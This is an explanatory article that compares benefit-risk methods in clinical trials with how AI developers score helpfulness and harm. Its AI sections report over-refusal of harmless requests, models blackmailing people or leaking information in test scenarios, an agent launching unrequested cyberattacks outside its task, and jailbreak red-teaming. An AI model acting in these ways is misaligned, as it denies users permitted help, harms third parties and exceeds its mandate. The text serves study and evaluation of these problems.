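Analysts can include harm in a pairwise comparison by ranking outcomes in a hierarchy. They compare two patients on the most important outcome and move to the next only if there is a tie. *An assessment of the benefit-risk balance of FOLFIRINOX in metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma*, for example, reanalysed a chemotherapy trial with one benefit outcome and one risk outcome. Analysts can also set a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie, as *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis* explains. If the threshold for survival is two months and one patient lives a week longer than the other, the pair is tied on survival and is compared on toxicity instead.

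DOOR instead places each patient on a single scale before any comparison. Hamasaki and colleagues find that three to six levels work well. A scale for infections might start with patients who are alive and had no bad events, then those who had one, two or three, and end with those who died. Failure of the antibiotic, a serious adverse event and an infectious complication each count as one event, partly because doctors in a survey rated the three as about equally important.

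Ranking alone doesn't solve the problem of treatments A and B. If patients who were both cured and harmed share the middle level with those who were neither cured nor harmed, all of A's patients are in the middle, while half of B's are at the top and half at the bottom. A patient on B then ranks above a patient on A in half of the pairs and below in the other half, so the DOOR probability is 50%. As Hamasaki and colleagues warn, a probability of 50% does not necessarily mean that the two arms had the same distribution of results.

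They recommend a second analysis, called partial credit, which grades each level from 0 to 100 and compares the average grades. If the top level gets 100 and the bottom level gets 0, B averages 50. A's average is the middle level's grade, so A is better if that grade is 80 and worse if it is 20. The grades resemble the scores that some trials use to choose a cancer dose and are just as much a matter of opinion.

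### A hierarchical endpoint in EMPULSE

In the EMPULSE trial, investigators randomly assigned 530 patients recovering from acute heart failure to empagliflozin or placebo. They compared patients in pairs, one from each group, first on time to death, then on the number of heart failure events in 90 days, then on the time to the first such event. If the pair was still tied, they compared the change in each patient's score on a symptom questionnaire.

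Pocock and colleagues report a win ratio of 1.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.71, and a net treatment benefit of 14.9 percentage points. Few patients died or had another heart failure event within 90 days, so 69.5% of pairs were still tied when the investigators reached the questionnaire. The questionnaire accounted for 8.8 of the 14.9 points. Empagliflozin therefore helped patients, but most of the measured benefit was in how they felt, although death ranked first in the hierarchy.

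EMPULSE also shows that a hierarchical endpoint can be far from a full measure of benefit and harm. Its hierarchy ranked outcomes of heart failure, so side effects of the drug that neither killed patients nor worsened their heart failure could affect the result only through the symptom questionnaire. The investigators reported these side effects separately.

### DOOR in antibiotic trials

The DOTS trial used DOOR as its primary endpoint. Its 200 participants had a complicated bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*, and initial treatment had already cleared the bacteria from their blood. Half then received two doses of dalbavancin, a long-acting antibiotic, a week apart. The others received standard intravenous antibiotics for a total of four to eight weeks, which usually requires a catheter in a vein throughout.

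In a trial of dalbavancin, investigators ranked each patient after 70 days on survival, clinical success, infectious complications, safety complications and quality of life. According to CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases, they chose this endpoint because it reflects what doctors and patients consider when choosing treatment. The probability of a better result with dalbavancin was 47.7% (confidence interval 39.8% to 55.7%). To claim superiority, the investigators needed the whole interval to be above 50%.

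The separate endpoints help to explain this result. Treatment succeeded in 73 of 100 patients on dalbavancin and 72 of 100 on standard therapy, while 40 patients on dalbavancin and 34 on standard therapy had a serious adverse event. Medical Dialogues' *Two-dose therapy for S. aureus bloodstream infections on par with standard treatment* reports that catheter-related blood clots and side effects that ended treatment were more common with standard therapy, but that these differences were diluted because the other outcomes were similar. A patient who wants to avoid weeks with a catheter would learn more from the separate results than from the 47.7% figure.

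Hamasaki and colleagues also applied DOOR to two older trials, with opposite effects on the conclusion. In DORI-05, a trial of doripenem and levofloxacin for urinary infections, every 1,000 patients on doripenem would have had 86 fewer treatment failures than on levofloxacin, but 48 more infectious complications, 29 more serious adverse events and three more deaths (a figure based on a single death in 748 patients). The differences in treatment failures and infectious complications were each statistically significant, but the DOOR probability, 51.0%, was not.

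ACTT-1 compared remdesivir with placebo in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Deaths, serious adverse events, and hospital stays on a ventilator or similar support were all somewhat less common on remdesivir, but none of these differences was significant on its own in the DOOR analysis. Combining the outcomes gave a DOOR probability of 53.3%, with an interval from 50.8% to 55.9%. This was evidence of a benefit that the separate tests did not detect, though the researchers planned the analysis only after the trial.

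### Hidden components and arbitrary rankings

Critics object that one number can hide opposite effects. A reader who saw only the 51.0% for doripenem might conclude that the drugs were alike, even though one was better at curing the infection and the other at avoiding complications. Supporters of DOOR agree that the number is not enough. Hamasaki and colleagues want investigators to analyse every component as well, and Pocock and colleagues want them to show how much each component contributed to the wins and losses. These recommendations answer the objection well if authors follow them and readers look beyond the headline result.

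A harder objection is that, in a hierarchy without thresholds, any difference in the first outcome outweighs all later ones. A cancer patient who lived one day longer than another would win the comparison even after spending months in hospital with toxicity. Every win also counts the same, whichever outcome decided it. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) criticise this equal weighting in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*. In EMPULSE, a win on a questionnaire score counted as much as a win on survival.

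The order can also vary. In 2025, PSI HTA ESIG, a group of statisticians who work on whether health systems should pay for treatments, noted that sponsors define their hierarchies in very different ways. Supporters consider some of this freedom useful. *Benefit-risk balance of S-1 versus UFT as adjuvant chemotherapy* points out that patients, doctors and regulators can each set their own order and compare the results. That works when everyone's results are published, but a company has to fix its order before it sees the data, as it does with the weights in a benefit-risk model.

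Hamasaki and colleagues reply that a simple endpoint also involves a ranking. An endpoint of "clinical failure" ranks death the same as unresolved symptoms, and an endpoint of survival ranks a patient on dialysis the same as one who has gone home well. They are right that every endpoint requires a choice of ranking. Partial credit lets readers check whether that choice changes the result. In DORI-05, with death graded 0, levofloxacin is ahead by about half a point out of 100 if one bad event earns a grade of 90 and two earn 60. If those grades are 50 and 25, doripenem is ahead by about 0.7. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so neither set of grades identifies a better drug.

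Barnhart (2026), in *Weighted Composite Endpoints Approach*, proposes returning to weights as an alternative to the win ratio. Pocock and colleagues write that weights had not been widely adopted, partly because researchers had trouble agreeing on them.

### Ties and the length of follow-up

The win ratio leaves out ties, so it can make a small effect look large. If 3% of pairs are wins, 2% are losses and 95% are ties, the win ratio is 1.5, the same as in the invented trial above. But the net treatment benefit is only 1 percentage point, compared with 12 in that trial.

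Two real trials show a similar contrast. In PARTNER, 358 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve received either a new valve inserted through a blood vessel or standard care. Many died or returned to hospital, so only 11.7% of pairs were ties. The win ratio was 1.87 and the net treatment benefit was 26.8 percentage points. When Pocock and colleagues reanalysed EMPEROR-Preserved with a hierarchy of death and hospital stays, 75.6% of pairs were ties. The win ratio was still 1.25, but the net benefit was under 3 percentage points.

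Pocock and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the net benefit next to the win ratio. Some statisticians prefer the win odds, which count half of the ties as wins and half as losses. In the invented trial, the win odds would be 56/44, or 1.27. Pocock and colleagues think this measure adds little insight. Hamasaki and colleagues advise against using any ratio to compare benefit and harm, because ratios, like relative risks, don't show how common each event is.

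The length of a trial can also change the result, even if the drug's effects stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug halves the yearly rate of first hospital stays from 0.20 to 0.10 per patient but has no effect on deaths, which occur at a rate of 0.10 in both arms. A hierarchy that compares deaths first would give these results:

| Follow-up | Pairs decided by death | Wins | Losses | Win ratio |
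|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 23% | 16% | 1.44 |
| 5 years | 63% | 51% | 41% | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 86% | 52% | 48% | 1.09 |

As more patients die, deaths decide more of the pairs, split evenly between wins and losses, and fewer pairs are left in which the drug's effect on hospital stays can count. A drug with no effect on hospital stays but a strong effect on deaths would have the opposite pattern. Investigators can reduce the problem by ranking all patients at a fixed time, as in DOTS, but they still have to choose the time. A win ratio, like an NNT, therefore means little without the length of time it covers.

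### When lower toxicity hides weaker efficacy

A combined endpoint can favour a drug that works less well because it causes less harm. In an invented example, an established antibiotic cures 80% of patients and seriously harms 40%, while a new one cures 65% and seriously harms 10%. With each drug, harm is equally common in cured and uncured patients. If failure and harm each count as one bad event, the new drug has a DOOR probability of 56%, although it cures 15 fewer patients per 100.

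Supporters could reply that this is what the endpoint is for, since the new drug also spares 30 patients a serious harm. That reply is convincing if doctors can cure the patients who remain uncured with another antibiotic, but much weaker if the infection may kill them after the trial ends.

The risk is greater when analysts break ties by how long each patient was treated. This version, called RADAR (response adjusted for duration of antibiotic risk), ranks patients with the same clinical result by days on antibiotics, with fewer days being better. The protocol for SHORTEN-2, *Study protocol for a randomized clinical trial to assess 7 versus 14-days*, combines RADAR with a five-level DOOR scale to compare short and long courses for bloodstream infections.

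In a hypothetical trial of this kind, 80% of patients are cured after 7 days of treatment and 90% after 14, and the rest are uncured. If each 7-day patient is paired with each 14-day patient, the 7-day patient has the better clinical result in 8% of pairs, the worse one in 18%, and the same one in 74%. Counting each tie as half gives the short course a DOOR probability of 45%. If everyone takes the planned number of days, RADAR breaks all the ties in favor of the short course, raising its probability of a better result to 82%, even though it leaves twice as many patients uncured.

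There is a good case for shorter courses, because unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. But this method would favour a shorter course almost regardless of whether it worked as well. The SHORTEN-2 investigators also planned to report treatment failures and a DOOR analysis without RADAR, which would reveal any loss of efficacy. The DOTS investigators separately tested whether dalbavancin's success rate was non-inferior, with a margin of 20 percentage points. It was, with a confidence interval from 11.5 points worse to 13.5 points better. A minimum standard for efficacy like this limits how much loss of benefit an improvement in safety can offset.

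### What regulators accept

In its 2022 guidance on trials with several endpoints, FDA accepts composite endpoints but warns that the overall result can mislead if the components differ greatly in importance and the drug mainly affects the least important one. FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a case study for companies developing drugs for rare diseases, describes the win ratio as suitable when there is clear agreement on how to rank the outcomes. The agency judges proposals case by case.

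The case study concerns mavorixafor, which FDA approved in 2024 for WHIM syndrome, a rare immune disorder that causes repeated infections and warts. The main trial had 31 participants. The company's planned analysis gave infections and warts equal weight and found no significant benefit. FDA had recommended the win ratio during trial planning, and its reviewers then applied it, comparing pairs of patients on infections first and on warts only if they tied on infections. Patients on mavorixafor won 174 pairs and lost 63, a win ratio of 2.76 (confidence interval 1.60 to 4.76).

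Infections decided 237 of the 238 pairs, and the remaining pair was a tie, so warts, on which the drug had no effect, did not affect the result. FDA had in effect replaced a combined endpoint with a comparison of infections alone. That was medically reasonable, because infections are the more dangerous part of the disease, but it makes the case weak evidence for combining outcomes. The case also shows how much the result can depend on the method, since the same 31 patients gave a negative result under one analysis and a strongly positive one under another.

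European regulators have been more reserved. The EMA's guideline on multiple endpoints requires that a composite make clinical sense and that the drug not worsen its more important components. Aguirre Dávila (2025), in *Hierarchical composite endpoints*, searched letters of scientific advice to companies. Of 2,524 letters that mentioned composites, 29 mentioned the win ratio. Among 2,268 letters that defined the primary endpoint with a composite, five used the word "hierarchical" and none mentioned the win ratio. Aguirre Dávila, a statistician at Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut giving his personal views, reported that regulators had rarely accepted hierarchical endpoints as primary but allowed them as secondary ones, with caveats. They worried that the results are hard to interpret clinically and might come from a minor tiebreaker.

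American and European regulators approved tafamidis for a heart disease caused by protein deposits after ATTR-ACT, a trial whose primary endpoint ranked 441 patients on survival and then on the number of cardiovascular hospital stays. Pocock and colleagues report a win ratio of 1.70, with a confidence interval from 1.26 to 2.29. Patients on tafamidis did better on each outcome separately, so the decision did not depend on accepting a trade-off between them.

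DOOR is at an earlier stage with regulators. *Development and Analysis of a Novel DOOR Endpoint for Complicated Intra-abdominal Infections* describes a version that researchers built using data from ten trials, with 5,473 participants in total, that companies had submitted to FDA. In cancer, PharmTech's *From Data to Insights* (2026) proposes using net treatment benefit to choose between doses under Project Optimus. The strongest endorsement comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which advises on drug safety but does not approve drugs. According to Hamasaki and colleagues, it recommends that investigators define a DOOR endpoint in the protocol and report it alongside the separate efficacy and safety endpoints.

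## How AI helpfulness and harm are scored today

AI developers also score benefit and harm separately. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to be helpful (doing what users ask) and harmless (not insulting people or helping them do damage). They usually gather evidence on the two qualities separately, but to train the model they have to combine that evidence into one signal of which answers are better.

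### Separate preference data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early version of this method. The researchers paid crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task, workers asked for help, for example with editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harm.

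The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which gives each reply a score r. The chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Experiments on how patients choose between treatments use the same formula. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes many replies and training adjusts it towards the higher-scoring ones.

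A preference model trained mainly on comparisons of helpfulness did much worse than chance on comparisons of harmlessness, and vice versa, because the reply that best fulfils a harmful request is often the most harmful one. A model trained on both kinds learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

Some early chatbots became too cautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and is easier to learn than being useful. Their data made the problem worse because red-teamers always chose the more harmful reply, so the comparisons showed the model what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. The researchers partly solved this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. In effect, that share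 determined how much helpfulness counted relative to harm, although nobody had stated this as a weight.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked replies to the same request separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Agreement may have been lower for the single preference because each worker had to decide privately how much harm a helpful answer could excuse.

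From these labels the team trained a reward model, R, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, C, which gives harmful replies a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. The chatbot's training then had the aim

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. To apply the limit, the training maximises

average R − λ × (average C + d)

and keeps adjusting λ, the weight on harm. The weight rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it is within it. The search for a cancer drug's maximum tolerated dose also works within a limit on harm.

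The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate ones also did worse than the adjustable weight. GPT-4, another language model, judged that comparison, so the result is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The team wrote or chose many of those prompts to provoke harmful replies, so the percentages are not estimates of how often the model would give such replies in ordinary use.

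A model can also meet an average limit while giving some harmful replies. Dai and colleagues first required every reply to be harmless, then switched to an average because the strict version was hard to train. Suppose, with invented numbers and d set to zero, that 90 replies have a cost of −2 and 10 have a cost of +8. The average is −1, so the model meets the limit even though a tenth of its replies are harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

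### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. Like the sugar pill sold as a cancer treatment, it would appear safe but help no one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and some rules reward this kind of blanket caution. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools.) Its main score is

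F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. In R-Judge, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so a program that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this F1 score is higher than those of five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records removes the program's advantage, because it then scores 0.5.

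Over-refusal tests make the same correction for chatbots by measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless requests outright when it ran with its original safety instructions. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, contains 80,000 seemingly dangerous but harmless requests, written with the help of language models. In its results, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that part of their apparent safety was a general tendency to refuse.

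Even with both rates, someone has to decide how much refusal to accept. In an invented example, model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 95% and 2%. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, X answers one of them and Y answers five. But X also refuses about 28,000 more harmless requests than Y, or 7,000 for each harmful answer it avoids. That many extra refusals might be justified to prevent help with a weapon but would not be to prevent a rude joke.

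Harmless and harmful requests can also be hard to tell apart. *Position* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a post encouraging people to build a strong national defence. The request is harmless by itself, but it may be harmful if the same user has just tried and failed to get a post promoting military aggression. A test made up of single requests would miss this difference.

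### Grading both qualities of one answer

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions with its GPT-5 models. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to comply or refuse based on the request. This works badly for questions that both a student and an arsonist might ask, because the wording doesn't show who is asking. The new method grades the answer instead. One grader scores its safety and another scores its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the training reward is the product of the two scores.

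An answer with a safety score of zero therefore earns nothing, however useful it is. A safe answer earns more if it explains the general principle or suggests a harmless alternative than if it simply refuses. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than its predecessor o3, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. These are the company's own results, and they depend on its definitions of safe and helpful.

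Multiplying the scores also preserves information that two separate averages lose. Suppose half of a model's answers are fully helpful and half are fully safe. The average reward is 0.5 if these are the same answers and zero if they are different ones. Treatments A and B in the previous section differed in the same way.

Developers publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has one set of tests for harmful requests and another for refusals of harmless ones. Most of the evidence of benefit in such cards comes from capability benchmarks, such as coding and science problems, which measure what a model can do rather than how much it helps its users.

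Other evaluators combine the results of several safety tests into one score. HELM Safety, for example, averages a model's results on five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that readers commonly take this average as a measure of the model's safety, although evaluators rarely check what such scores measure.

### Safety scores and general capability

If a safety score mostly reflects how capable a model is, a developer who reports it alongside a capability score is reporting nearly the same thing twice. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) urged researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, rather than safety alone. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety and capability scores were related.

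They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. Each model's capability score was a weighted sum of its results, with weights chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the table, a higher safety benchmark score always means a safer model.

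| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
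| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore build a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

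The choice of metric can create such a link by itself, as their example of calibration shows. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right in a share a of cases,

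Brier score = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term measures calibration. A hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time, with a stated confidence of 60%, is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24. Another that is right 95% of the time, with a stated confidence of 80%, is badly calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.07. Across real chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

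### Objections and later tests

A safety improvement can be real even when the safety score correlates highly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models grow, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that growth will not solve. Their finding is therefore a better reason to deny a developer credit for separate safety work than to doubt the score.

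A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, as the authors acknowledge. A test that gave out random numbers would have a correlation near zero. A strong negative correlation also means that the score is not independent of capability. The figure of −0.88 for biological knowledge means that capability predicts this score very well, with more capable models scoring as less safe. This is true almost by definition, because the test counts correct answers to science questions as unsafe.

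The estimate of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because its creators had proposed it for research on supervising advanced AI, but many readers would call it a capability test. The individual correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low, but the 95% confidence interval for a measured value of 0.4 would run from about 0 to 0.7.

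Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. BBQ is meant to measure bias, but the version that scores the accuracy of answers ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Companies often report that version's score as the only bias result for a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks for the same quality often ranked models differently. Either some of them don't measure what their names suggest, or researchers mean different things by the same word. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes part of the difficulty as a proxy of a proxy, because a test prompt represents a real harm and a number then represents the model's response.

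Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between safety and capability can depend on how a single benchmark is scored. Across 20 models, R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, down from 0.85 among the first nine models tested. There also appeared to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the correlation went from −0.64 among seven models to 0.02 among 18. Correlations from a handful of models are therefore a poor basis for claims about whether safety and capability conflict.

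AgentHarm also has the opposite problem to safetywashing. It scores how much of each harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores for scientific knowledge, had the highest safety score of the 18 models. On R-Judge, it wrongly labelled 96% of the safe records unsafe. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, the more knowledgeable models tended to blackmail people or leak information more often (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety).

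The relationship between helpfulness and harm can also differ between models and between answers. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper from the group behind Safe RLHF, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and whether people had labelled it safe, but the two qualities conflicted strongly in Anthropic's red-teaming data. This may be because Anthropic's workers chose harmful replies on purpose, while the BeaverTails workers judged the two qualities of each answer separately.

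### Uplift

A harmful answer matters less if the user could have found the same information with a search engine. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful uplift with the ratio

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

The people without AI should still have the internet and other ordinary tools, or the AI will seem to add more than it does. The paper also recommends testing the AI alone, to see whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its solution. For ethical reasons, participants have to work on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and success at the safe tasks may not predict success at the dangerous ones.

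Like a relative risk, the ratio leaves out how common success is. If people succeed only with AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the AI has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small study it could also be luck, since one success among 50 people with AI and none among 50 without it would be enough to make U infinite.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) measured uplift in a randomised laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, they assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants attempted five biology tasks that together resembled a procedure for working with viruses. The primary endpoint was completing the procedure, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. That gives a U of 0.79, with a rough 95% confidence interval from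 0.2 to 2.8.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The results are therefore compatible with both no benefit and a more than twofold increase in the chance of success.

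Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect a study should be able to detect. Hong's trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase, but it would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A doubling might matter for a harm as grave as a biological weapon, and as with heart attacks in diabetes trials, the lack of a significant difference is not evidence of safety. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced.

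Developers now report their own judgements of uplift. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Refusal tests and uplift studies both start with a person who wants to do something harmful, but an agent can also cause harm while carrying out a harmless task. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested for this in simulated computer networks. According to The Next Web (September 2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested cyberattack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. This figure is for the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is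 in a simulation.

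## Whether an AI system can have a therapeutic index

The therapeutic index is a harmful dose divided by a helpful one, so it needs one adjustable quantity and two outcomes that change with it. An AI system as a whole has no such quantity, because asking a chatbot twice as many questions doesn't double the strength of each answer. But developers and users control several settings that resemble a dose.

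| Possible dose | Benefit to plot | Harm to plot |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of activation steering | The intended change in the model's answers | Losses in accuracy, fluency or safety |
| Strictness of a refusal filter | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| Permissions and tools | Tasks completed | Runs with an action outside the task |
| Length of unsupervised work | Tasks completed without a person's help | Runs with an action outside the task |

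The "drug" is something a developer does to the model in the first two rows and the AI system's freedom to act in the last two.

### Steering strength

While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. To steer it, researchers average the activations for two kinds of prompt, such as those it should refuse and those it should answer, and take the difference, r. They then add a multiple of r to the activations x as the model writes:

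steered activations = x + αr

The steering strength α is the closest thing in AI to a dose in milligrams. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes something like a therapeutic window: weak steering fails to change the model's behaviour, strong steering damages its performance, and users find a suitable strength by ad hoc tuning.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, plotted both curves for steering that makes a model refuse more. They tested Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model gave the wrong response to half of each. With a direction learned from general safety prompts, the results were:

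| Strength (α) | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

These results give a rough index. Assuming the steered model still refused the 50 harmful prompts it had refused before, a strength of 10 stopped 45 of the 50 harmful answers, so the ED50 is below 10. Refusals of harmless prompts climb back to 50% at a strength of about 25, so the index is at least 2.5. The ratio has no units, which is useful because strengths differ greatly between models. One Llama model reached near-total refusal at a strength of only 2.5.

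The harm curve has an odd shape, however, because refusals of harmless prompts fall by half before they rise. The choice of prompts may partly explain this. Half of the harmless prompts were included because the unsteered model had refused them, and some of those refusals may have been borderline. An index from this test would not apply to ordinary conversations, in which the model makes far fewer mistakes even without steering.

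Joad and colleagues also steered with ten other directions, including one learned from requests that treat the model as human. At a strength of 30, that direction made the model refuse 38% of harmless prompts, compared with 66% for a direction learned from requests for help with crimes. At a strength of 60, it also reached 66%, and the model then refused about as many harmful prompts as it did with the crime direction at 30. In pharmacological terms, its lower refusal rate at 30 reflects lower potency, with hardly any difference in selectivity.

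Plotting harm directly against benefit avoids this confusion because the graph leaves out dose. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, did this for 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. They scored how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept, from 0 to 2, and averaged the losses on eleven measures, including mathematics, fluency, bias and resistance to misuse. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. On the larger model, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with an average loss of about 12% of each measure's range. On both models, any steering method with a larger effect than a well-written instruction also had more side effects. However, the average weights all eleven measures equally, and individual methods beat the instruction on some of them.

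These are small models from 2024, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same kind of damage on the newer Qwen3.6-27B, whose answers became less coherent as uniform steering got stronger.

### Refusal filters

A refusal filter gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold is like raising the dose. Steering towards refusal has a similar purpose, and *OPIUM* (2026) measured its benefit and harm on separate sets of prompts. When steered with a standard refusal direction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 14.1% of 320 harmful prompts, down from 32.5%. It also gave full answers to 38.4% of 318 harmless prompts, down from 56.3%.

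The differences correspond to an NNT of 5.4 for harmful prompts and an NNH of 5.6 for harmless ones. Although these numbers are close, steering would affect many more harmless requests in practice because they are far more common. If one request in 1,000 were harmful (an invented figure), steering would prevent about 18 harmful answers in 100,000 requests and lose about 17,900 full answers to harmless ones. This estimate of the loss is too high, because the harmless test prompts were of a kind that tends to trigger refusals. If only 1% of harmless requests were like them, the loss would be about 180 answers, or ten for each harmful answer prevented.

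A more selective method from the same paper improved both results. Harmful answers fell only to 27.5%, but full answers to harmless prompts rose to 61.3%. On a Llama model, full answers were just two percentage points more common than with the standard direction.

### Permissions

An agent needs permission to read files, send messages or change records. More permissions let it finish more tasks and do more damage, but sets of permissions can't always be ranked on a single scale. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. To read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and lets the agent change data. The other covers 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only, so neither is simply the smaller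 dose.

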